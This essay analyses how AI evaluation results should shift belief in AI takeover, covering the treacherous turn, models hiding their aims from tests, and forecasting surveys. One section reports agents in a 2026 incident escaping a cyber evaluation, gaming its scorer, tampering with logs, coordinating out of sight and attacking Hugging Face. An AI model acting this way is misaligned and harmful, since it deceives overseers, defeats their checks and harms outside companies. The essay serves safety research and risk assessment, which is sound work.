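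On this account, the pessimists have already predicted better than people who thought powerful AI was impossible or generations away. Critics reply that others, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, made the same broad predictions. They add that a theory that justifies 99% confidence in catastrophe should also predict something distinctive beforehand, just as an astronomer who is sure that an asteroid will hit the Earth can say where in the sky to look for it. The two sides disagree about whether AI is more like the asteroid or the chess game.

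The relational sense is more useful for updating, because Bayes' rule depends only on the likelihood ratio. But if no observation has yet separated the pessimist's view from the optimist's, the odds between the two are still her prior odds, and she can justify a credence of 99% only by argument. A very confident optimist has the same problem. In the Barnett and colleagues discussion, one commenter put the chance that a single being will dominate all others within ten years at less than 0.001%, and said this limit was just a guess.

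### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

A hypothesis can also predict that the tests will mislead. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) compares this kind of reasoning with sceptical theism, a position in the debate about God.

One argument against God's existence is that some suffering serves no greater good, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow such suffering. The philosopher William Rowe gave the example of a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody around to see it. He argued that because the suffering seems pointless, it probably is. Sceptical theists reject that inference because they think humans know too little about what is good, and about which goods depend on which evils, to say that God has no reason to allow the deer's suffering.

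The AI version starts with a proposal to keep a new system in a closed environment, test it repeatedly and release it only if it seems benevolent. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that a sufficiently intelligent unfriendly system would behave well until human opposition no longer mattered. He called this the treacherous turn. Danaher argues that Bostrom and the sceptical theists both reject inferences from how things seem to how they are, on the grounds that the AI or God understands far more than we do. He is sympathetic to Bostrom and says that legitimate concerns about AI can survive his criticism.

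Critics of sceptical theism say that accepting it has serious consequences. If any suffering might serve a hidden purpose, for example, it is less clear that people should try to prevent it. Danaher argues that accepting the possibility of a treacherous turn could have similarly serious consequences. In his view, people could either reject Bostrom's position because it leads to an absurd result or treat that result as another reason to share Bostrom's alarm.

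Believing a hypothesis that predicts no early warning also makes safety research harder. A researcher who invents a new training method needs to find out whether it works. If she believes good behaviour is never reassuring, she can't use it as evidence that the method worked or that one model is safer than another. She would need evidence the system can't affect by behaving well, perhaps from studying its internal workings.

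Danaher asks whether any amount of test evidence would reassure Bostrom. He says "maybe", but finds that Bostrom's book does not make it obvious. He is doubtful partly because Bostrom wants people to take devastating outcomes seriously even when they are improbable. That is a reason to take precautions, but it does not make a test result less informative. The treacherous turn makes good behaviour worthless as evidence only if a dangerous system is exactly as likely as a safe one to pass the test. If concealment sometimes fails, a pass is at least slightly reassuring.

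### What a clean test is worth

The takeover hypothesis, as used here, is the claim that a model would overpower people once it could. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test would catch the model misbehaving with probability 0.1 if the hypothesis is true and 0.01 if it is false. These are the test's detection rate and false-alarm rate. A test of skill has the same two rates, but here the hypothesis itself is a reason to expect a low detection rate.

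Catching the model multiplies the odds by 0.1 / 0.01, or 10. A clean test multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.99, or about 0.91. Someone whose credence starts at 10% would move to about 53% after a catch and about 9.2% after a clean test. She should give a clean test a probability of about 98%, so her credence will probably fall slightly.

If a hypothesis makes a dangerous test result more likely, it makes a clean result less likely. Anyone who would treat a dangerous result as evidence for the hypothesis must therefore treat a clean one as at least some evidence against it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone in 2018 who violated this rule, because they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort.

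Yudkowsky and Soares say that the blackmail and cheating fit their theory better than they fit its rival, so they must treat the absence of such behaviour as evidence against their theory, even if only weak evidence. Likewise, critics who count friendly conversations against the theory must count unfriendly behaviour in its favour, even when that behaviour looks human.

### Fifty clean tests

Fifty clean tests in a row, each multiplying the odds by 0.91, would cut the odds by a factor of about 117 and take her credence from 10% to under 0.1%, but only if the tests are independent given each hypothesis.

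A lasting disposition to conceal would break that condition, because a model that hides its aims in the first test will probably hide them in the fiftieth for the same reason. The table compares three assumptions that give the same result for a single test.

| If the takeover hypothesis is true | After 1 clean test | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each test has a separate 10% chance of catching the model | 9.2% | 4.1% | 0.09% |
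| Half of such models are never caught, and the rest have a 20% chance of being caught in each test | 9.2% | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| One such model in ten is caught in every test, and the rest never are | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |

In the first row, false alarms are independent too. In the other two, one safe model in a hundred sets off a false alarm on every test, and the rest never do. In the last row, forty-nine of the fifty tests add no evidence. In the middle row, the tests gradually rule out the clumsy models, but no number of clean results can cut the odds by much more than half, because half of the dangerous models would always pass.

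A perfect record can even make someone more worried. Suppose dangerous models behave as in the last row, while safe models fail each test independently with a 1% chance. A safe model then has only a 61% chance of passing all fifty tests, compared with 90% for a dangerous one, so a perfect record raises her credence from 10% to about 14%. Exactly one failure should reassure her, because it would rule out the takeover hypothesis: on these assumptions, a dangerous model fails either every test or none.

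Finding a test that concealment is unlikely to defeat is much more useful than repeating similar tests. If a new kind of test caught half of all dangerous models, with the same 1% false-alarm rate, a single clean result would roughly halve the odds, about as much as fifty of the old tests do in the middle row.

Evaluators might also get informative results by testing models that are not yet good at concealment. Barnett and colleagues expect a long stage in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but could not conquer humanity. People could notice and correct problems during that stage. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a solution developed while AI is weak must work the first time on an AI that is strong enough to take over.

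S.K. cites *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a company improves its models step by step but cannot read the reasoning of an intermediate one, and so misses its misalignment. *AI 2027* concedes that misalignment would be much easier to notice if models at that stage still reasoned mostly in faithful English. Both sides could therefore say in advance how much readable reasoning would raise the detection rate. A test that found no misalignment would then be stronger evidence if evaluators could read the model's reasoning.

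### Conditions for an informative model of extinction

Theory might help if waiting for clear evidence is too dangerous. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction. They call it Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They ask what a formal model would need before anyone could use it to evaluate an argument for the hypothesis, and take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

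They illustrate the method with a rocket. Alice says her rocket will reach the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved. A crude model might help them evaluate Bob's argument if it includes the Moon's motion, but a model in which the Moon stands still can't, however accurate it is in other ways.

The argument for extinction has four steps, and each one requires something of the model:

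| Step in the argument | What the model needs | An example without it |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly | Things people care about must not be basic elements of the model | An agent with two actions, "help" and "harm" |
| A badly specified goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its environment | Almost anything in the environment can be changed or taken apart | A virtual conference venue made of inert parts |
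| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A racing game in which the worst outcome is a boat crash |
| A powerful agent can get around restrictions | At least one way around them, such as copying itself or tampering with a restriction that is part of the environment | A model of the Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

The model's builders must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate. For a rigorous proof, experts would have to be able to find strategies for the agent and show that they are near-optimal. The real world meets every condition except this last one. Simple toy problems can meet it, but they lack features the argument depends on.

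Each condition seems to make the model more complex, so a model that meets them all may be too complex to analyse. Experimenting with increasingly powerful AI instead would add to the danger if the danger is real. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that AI extinction might be "invisible" to existing scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real.

The warning is reasonable, but it should not make anyone more confident of extinction. Present methods would find nothing whether the risk was undetectable or absent, so finding nothing does not change how likely the risk is. The conclusion is also tentative. Kovarik and colleagues allow that researchers might split the problem into simpler parts and study those separately, and their hypothesis concerns unlimited optimisation, which may never be achievable.

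Evaluations can contribute to that piecemeal approach. Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, tests whether a model can get past security controls, which bears on the fourth step. It can't test the whole argument because none of its outcomes represents human extinction.

### Updates that a person can see coming

Even if AI's behaviour gives no warning, a person may grow more worried as they see AI become more capable. Carlsmith asks when this is rational. He points out that Bayesians can often predict which direction their credence will move, but they cannot expect it to rise or fall on average.

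In his example, someone is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She puts the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her overall credence is 42%. When she finds out, her credence will probably rise by 8 points, to 50%, but there is a 20% chance that it will fall by 32 points, to 10%.

This also limits how much more worried she can expect to become. The probability that her credence will ever grow by a factor of x is at most 1/x. A person at 1% should therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. A sceptic who puts catastrophe at one in five million must see at most a 0.01% chance of encountering evidence that takes him above 0.2%.

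Carlsmith once put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that the relevant advanced systems would exist by then at 65%, which implied a risk of less than 8% if they did. He realised that if he were actually facing such systems, he would be much more frightened than a risk that low would justify, and he soon more than doubled the 5% estimate.

Another of his examples, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, closely fits a hypothesis with no early warning. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. She thinks any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so she puts her risk of death at 8%. She will probably see no sign, and her estimate will then rise to 10%, even though she expects to survive.

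For AI, capability tests can show that the waterfall is coming, but a model that conceals its aims leaves her unsure how big it is. She can therefore think catastrophe unlikely and still expect to become more worried as models improve, without contradicting herself. But in the boat example, her estimate should stop at 10%. If the missing sign raises it to 50%, either her old numbers or her new ones are wrong. Carlsmith adds that she should not keep an estimate just to stay consistent with a mistake.

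### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a cyber evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Reports on the attack followed on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

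*The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Summarizing the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation, within four hours. They then spent days trying to make its scorer accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

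METR found that the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. Both sides of the unfalsifiability dispute can reconcile this finding with their views. Barnett and colleagues had listed reward hacking, in which a model games its score, among the most plausible future risks. Yudkowsky and Soares had cited cheating as a sign of alien drives, and here the cheating led to an attack on a real company.

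Neither the Mechanize essay nor the passages it quotes from the book gives a probability for an event like this. METR came closer to a forecast in an assessment from before the incident. URIBurner's summary of it, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, says that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them robust against active efforts to shut them down. This warning was relevant, but "plausibly" could mean 5% or 50%.

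A reader therefore has to supply the likelihoods after the event, when it is easy to choose ones that suit her view. As an example with invented numbers, suppose she divides a 10% credence in takeover equally between models that stay quiet until they can win and models that give warnings on the way. She thinks an attack like this had a 2% chance of happening if the quiet version is true, 40% if the noisy version is, and 10% if there will be no takeover. She also expects half of the attacks in the noisy version to be about the scorer, compared with 95% in the other two cases.

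| Hypothesis | Before | After the attack | After the finding on motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, quiet until the model can win | 5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Takeover, with warnings | 5% | 18.0% | 10.4% |
| No takeover | 90% | 81.1% | 88.6% |
| Any takeover | 10% | 18.9% | 11.4% |

The attack nearly doubles her credence in a takeover, and the finding on motive reverses most of that increase. But her credences in the two takeover hypotheses move in opposite directions. A system waiting until it could win would have had good reason not to attack a company in a way that people would notice. The incident is therefore evidence against perfect concealment, at least for these models, even though it makes takeover as a whole somewhat more probable.

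She should also not treat the 700 participants as 700 separate pieces of evidence. They ran in the same evaluation and shared messages, so one agent's decision to join could easily have influenced the next. The record of what they did is also not fully reliable, since 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze.

Further investigation could produce better evidence. The Decoder reports that METR wants inquiries into such incidents to establish whether agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. If OpenAI traced the behaviour to its training and it stopped after a correction, that would support Barnett and colleagues' view that developers can make AI safer by finding and fixing problems. If similar attacks returned in a different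 form, that would favour Yudkowsky and Soares. Both sides could publish their probabilities for these results in advance.

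## How far experts say evaluation results would move them

A few surveys have asked people to say in advance how a test result would change their credence in an AI catastrophe, or in a development that could lead to one. Their answers let readers work out the likelihoods that people on each side use.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, including AI safety researchers (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). They found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through a wider search. They chose the groups for their opposing views, so the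 answers don't represent expert opinion as a whole. They later presented the work in the journal Risk Analysis, as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

The participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median sceptic started at 0.10% and the median concerned participant at 25%. After eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. By then each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

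Participants and organisers also suggested about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers might change someone's mind and would mostly be known by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of these questions and about an hour on each of another four. For each question, they estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of catastrophe given a yes. The researchers then calculated what probability of catastrophe each person would have to assign after a no.

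One crux about dangerous-capability evaluations was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by 31 December 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves without human help, acquire resources, and resist shutdown outside a controlled environment. Evaluators would have to show this in real-world conditions or a close simulation, but could apply their own standard of effectiveness. The median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

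### Measuring an expected update

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the cruxes by two measures, which are easiest to explain using two participants they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Probability that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Credence in catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
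| Credence in catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The value of information is how far a person should expect an answer to move their credence. Yael's credence has a 31.5% chance of rising by 7.6 points and a 68.5% chance of falling by 3.5 points, so the average size of the change is about 4.8 points. For Blake, the average is less than a hundredth of a point.

The researchers preferred a logarithmic version, because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If p is the present credence and q the later one, the size of a change is

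D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average of D over the two answers, weighted by each answer's probability. Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the value of learning whether the catastrophe will happen, which is the maximum possible. The evaluation crux's value is 1.35% of that maximum for Yael and about 0.01% for Blake.

Bayes' rule gives the likelihoods that these answers imply. Yael must think evaluators have a 42% chance of finding the abilities if a catastrophe is coming and a 28% chance otherwise, a Bayes factor of about 1.5. Blake's figures are 16.5% and 15%, a Bayes factor of 1.1. Blake would need about forty independent findings of that strength to reach a 10% probability of catastrophe.

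### Measuring an expected convergence

The value of discrimination is how much an answer should narrow the gap between two people. Blake and Yael disagree about how likely a yes is, so the researchers combined their probabilities by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 22.2%. The expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = about 21.7 points

That is 1.0 point less than the original gap of 22.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report a fall of 1.2 points, to 21.48, because they measured the narrowing as 5.35% on a logarithmic scale and then applied that percentage to the gap in points. The 22.7-point gap is between one pair, Blake and Yael, and is not an average. They were in the middle when the researchers ranked all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant by the percentage of disagreement removed.

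Even the expected one-point narrowing depends on combining Yael's and Blake's probabilities that evaluators will find the abilities. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a person's possible later credences must average to their present one. With Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9. If evaluators do find the abilities, Blake and Yael will end up further apart than before. They are likely to converge only because evaluators probably won't find them, which would somewhat reassure Yael.

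This was still the project's best crux for bringing people's views closer together. Either its ten-minute or its one-hour version was the most convergent question for 49 of the 121 pairs, compared with only seven for the next best question.

### What else would move the two groups

The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the abilities. The median concerned participant would stay at 25% after a finding and drop to 22.8% without one. Concerned participants disagreed about which direction a finding would move them. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others thought it would show that evaluations worked and might prompt governments to act, which would make them less worried.

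Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates, a result that would not move the median sceptic at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared. If so, participants trusted their peers to interpret that evidence more than they trusted themselves to specify it in advance.

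These answers are from spring 2023, when GPT-4 was new. The rogue deployments that METR considered plausible in early 2026 would not have survived active efforts to shut them down, so they fall short of the third ability in the crux.

### The 2025 pilot on automated AI research

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute reported a pilot survey with a narrower question. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up at least threefold. This meant that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, so doubling both quadruples it.

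The experts' median probability of acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that by 2027 AI systems would outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, so the gap fell from 12 points to 2.5. METR concluded that seeing whether AI reaches this level would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration.

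The experts' rise from 20% to 20.5% is hard to interpret. If a threefold acceleration required AI this good, so small a rise would mean they were already about 98% sure that AI would get there by 2027. More plausibly, the eight experts' individual forecasts changed more, in both directions, than the medians show, or some experts expected progress to accelerate by another route. METR warns that some of its aggregate figures are fragile.

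The survey also asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption halving or doubling within a year. The superforecasters' median estimates were below 0.5% for all four, while the experts' were above 18%. When asked to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, but the gap remained. Experts generally thought a threefold acceleration would imply artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work. Superforecasters were split on that, and expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the extreme events.

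A test result can therefore change a forecast of acceleration a lot and forecasts of its consequences much less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superforecaster gives an extreme event a 0.4% probability and thinks it is five times as likely with acceleration as without it. If a test result raised their probability of acceleration from 8% to 18%, their probability of the event would rise only to about 0.52%, an increase of less than a third.

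### Narrow and broad hypotheses

In the Institute's 2025 survey on AI and biological risk, respondents estimated what the yearly risk would be if a model matched expert virologists on a test. Their median estimate reportedly rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. A fivefold rise would be close to the one Righetti's reviewers gave for his two capability thresholds (last row of the table).

| Panel | Assumed result | Hypothesis | Median before | Median after |
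|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | Evaluators find the three abilities | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Concerned, 2023 | The same | The same | 25% | 25% |
| Superforecasters, 2025 | AI beats researchers on month-long projects | Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 8% | 18% |
| Experts, 2025 | The same | The same | 20% | 20.5% |
| Righetti's reviewers | AI crosses both thresholds | Epidemic in a given year | 0.1% | 0.6% |

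The largest change in percentage points is on a narrow hypothesis, acceleration, while the largest proportional change is the sceptics' tenfold rise on the broadest hypothesis. But the sceptics thought the result had only a 1% chance of happening, so they expected to move very little. The METR summary gives no median probability for the month-long result, so nobody can calculate the expected update from it in the same way.

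The table only weakly supports the idea that evaluation results change experts' estimates more for narrow hypotheses, because the panels, periods and assumed results all differ, and Righetti's reviewers had read his estimates before giving their own. The pilot offers better support, since the same people nearly agreed on acceleration after one assumed result but stayed far apart on its consequences after another. This is the dilution we would expect when a hypothesis combines several claims.

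### Results that people already expected

In the pilot, both groups agreed that they would learn little about acceleration if AI scored above human level on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day. Many already expected such a score by 2027. One participant called it very likely, and another gave it at least a 50% chance. Seeing a result X can multiply a credence by at most 1/P(X), so someone who was 90% sure of the result can't raise any credence by more than a ninth of its earlier value.

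This doesn't explain the small updates in 2023. The concerned group gave the evaluation crux a 25% probability, so a finding could have raised their credence up to fourfold, and the sceptics gave it 1%, which allowed up to a hundredfold rise. The sceptics' expected update had to be small on any question because their starting credence was so low.

### Disputes about later steps

The 2023 participants mostly agreed that AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about three things that capability tests provide little evidence about: whether such AI would develop goals that led it to kill people, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond.

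The table for Blake and Yael confirms this. If Yael adopted Blake's 15% probability for the evaluation crux and changed nothing else, Yael's credence in catastrophe would fall only from 22.9% to 21.1%. Disagreement about what evaluators will find therefore accounts for less than two points of their 22.7-point gap. The rest comes from disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is given the same finding.

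For other pairs, a single question could settle the disagreement. Suppose two people put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and 40%, but agree that it is 90% likely if explosive economic growth arrives by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree almost entirely about whether that growth will come, so finding out would settle their dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks such a question is unlikely to exist for people who disagree a lot, since they would already disagree less if it did. The growth example shows that this argument isn't a proof, but it fits what the project found.

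The two groups also disagree about timing. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low human wellbeing and the loss of half the population, the median estimate was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics put most of it later. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the median concerned participant. A test in 2030 would therefore give the sceptics little evidence about what will happen in the 2200s.

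### Errors in reported updates

People may also be poor at predicting their own updates. The 2023 project asked twice about escalating disasters, in which AI causes at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage and then, within three years, causes an event at least ten times as large. Concerned participants' median credence in catastrophe after such disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17%, lower than their starting estimate, when they spent about an hour. One of them said 90% and another 6%. If more thought can reverse the direction of a group's median update, the exact figures for the other cruxes deserve little trust either.

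The differences in reported updates are partly due to how vaguely the questions are worded. "Evaluators find the three abilities" covers both a model that barely meets the criteria and one that can evade a determined government. One sceptic, James, said a finding might mean only weak versions of the abilities. Someone who expects dangerous AI will more readily imagine the alarming version. Two people could therefore report very different updates even if they would react identically to the same detailed test report. To update on a vague result, people have to judge how likely each version of it is, as they do with a vague hypothesis.

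Participants' estimates also didn't always change during the project in the ways their own answers suggested. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered theirs in those two months because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason.

Real results can substantially change people's estimates on narrow questions. After seeing the result of the laboratory trial with novices, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study cut their estimate for the language-model group from 27% to 7%, even though the second figure was for newer models. This revision was larger than most of the hypothetical ones.

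Once a result that a survey asked experts to assume has happened, surveyors could compare how far the experts said they would update with how far they did. The biological-risk survey may already allow this comparison, given o3's score on virology troubleshooting. If the same respondents now gave a yearly risk near their old baseline, either they had imagined a more capable model than the test required or their conditional answers poorly predicted how they would update.
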